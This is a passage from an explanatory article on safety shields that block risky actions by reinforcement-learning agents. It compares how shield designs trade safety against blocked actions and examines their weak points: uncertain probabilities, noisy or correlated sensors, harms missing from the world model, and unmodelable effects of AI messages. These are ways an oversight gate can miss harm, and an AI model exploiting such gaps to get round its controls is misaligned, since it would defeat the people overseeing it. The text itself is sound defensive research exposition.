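| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% |
| Drone delivery, small area | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Drone delivery, large area | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

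The shield that permitted only the safest actions reduced harm to zero in every task but usually blocked most of the AI's proposed actions. The fixed-margin shield broke the limit in two tasks but did better than the online shield in the large delivery area. The online shield always met the limit, but it blocked 6% of the AI's actions even in the corridor, where the AI met the limit without help. With a 5% limit, every shield in the corridor task allowed only 2%.

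These figures count blocked actions, not lost performance, and blocking one action can matter more than blocking many others. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second, including simulation time, so it is fast enough for most of the control loops considered earlier.

Advocates reply that blocking can also help an AI learn. Jansen and colleagues found that shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer practice runs in Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar benefit in a game with a pursuer. Software computes the shield once, before training, based on the worst possible moves by the pursuer. The learner can then concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid capture.

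The reply is weaker when the probabilities come from data. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the AI never collects the data that could narrow the range. Brorholt and colleagues also consider an optimistic shield, which uses the 10% figure and permits the action. The AI can then collect the missing data, but it may exceed the limit in the meantime. Collecting the data in a simulator or test hall avoids this choice if the results carry over to real use.

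Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the running allowance to models with uncertain probabilities. With too little data, they sometimes could not build a shield because no policy provably met the limit. With more data, the learner's rewards approached those of a learner whose shield used the true probabilities. Learners whose shields used single best estimates of the probabilities often earned good rewards but frequently broke the limit when data were limited. They measured safety on only 15 runs for each of three training seeds, too few to confirm a small probability of harm, so the assurance for their shield comes mainly from the proof.

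### States known only through noisy sensors

The gate needs the current state, but it has only sensor readings. Suppose passing through a doorway has a 0.1% risk of a collision if the doorway is empty and a 5% risk if someone is in it. The camera reports that it is empty, and such reports are right 98% of the time. The risk is then

$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.002,$$

about twice what it would be with a perfect camera.

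The accounting still works if the gate uses the average of $V$ over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given all the readings so far. If the expected next average never exceeds the current one under the chosen actions, the average is a supermartingale. The fallback controller must then also keep its bound using only the readings.

This requires an accurate model of the sensor's errors. If sunlight is blinding a camera that takes ten readings a second, all ten may be wrong for the same reason. A gate that treats them as independent will soon calculate a probability close to 1 that an occupied doorway is empty. If engineers can't justify probabilities for the errors, the gate must again assume the worst possible state. In the example, this means using the full 5%, and the gate may block the doorway permanently.

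The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines uncertain readings with logical rules to estimate how likely each action is to be safe, then makes the AI less likely to choose the riskier ones rather than rejecting them outright. The AI can learn from these adjustments, whereas outright rejection can prevent it from finding the best policy. But the shield doesn't limit the total risk. If an AI is equally likely to choose an action that is 90% safe or one that is 100% safe, weighting them by these figures lowers the risk per choice only from 5% to about 4.7%.

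### Actions without an adequate model

Engineers can list the possible outcomes of a robot's next movement and estimate their probabilities. But when an AI system sends someone a message, the effects depend on what the reader believes, whom they tell and what they do next, and nobody has a model that gives reliable probabilities for all of this.

Leaving these effects out of the model would be dangerous because the omitted harm would add nothing to the expected next value, and the gate would pass the message. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification and to overestimate them where feasible. They concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general but point to theoretical proposals and definitions that work in particular settings.

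One conservative approach is to assume in the world model that the person who reads the AI's message might do anything within their power. Suppose an AI that manages a power grid sends instructions to an engineer in the control room. If the engineer acts only through the control desk, and automatic safeguards limit the damage from anything they can do there, then a bound on that damage holds whatever the message contains. For a message to a member of the public, the worst case includes almost anything a person can do, so the bound on the probability of harm is close to 1 and the gate blocks every message.

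Another approach is to replace free text with a small set of standard messages, such as "open breaker 7", whose consequences engineers can model. This suits a control room, but it would remove most of the value of an AI system that answers questions or negotiates contracts.

Ammann's list of possible applications includes many areas with established models, such as energy dispatch, railway signalling and medical devices. In some of these applications, the system would only advise people, and its recommendations would come with guarantees relative to a formal model. Such a guarantee can cover what happens if people follow the recommended plan, but not every way they might respond to it.

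Even where a model exists, people may change their behaviour because of the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the limits of testing with the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. The example applies equally to a gate whose probabilities come from older traffic data.

The experimental evidence for shields comes from grid worlds, games and simulated machines, where the designers could specify every possible outcome. It supports using gates for physical control tasks with good models. Advocates have not yet shown that a gate can provide a useful bound for open-ended messages without blocking nearly all of them.
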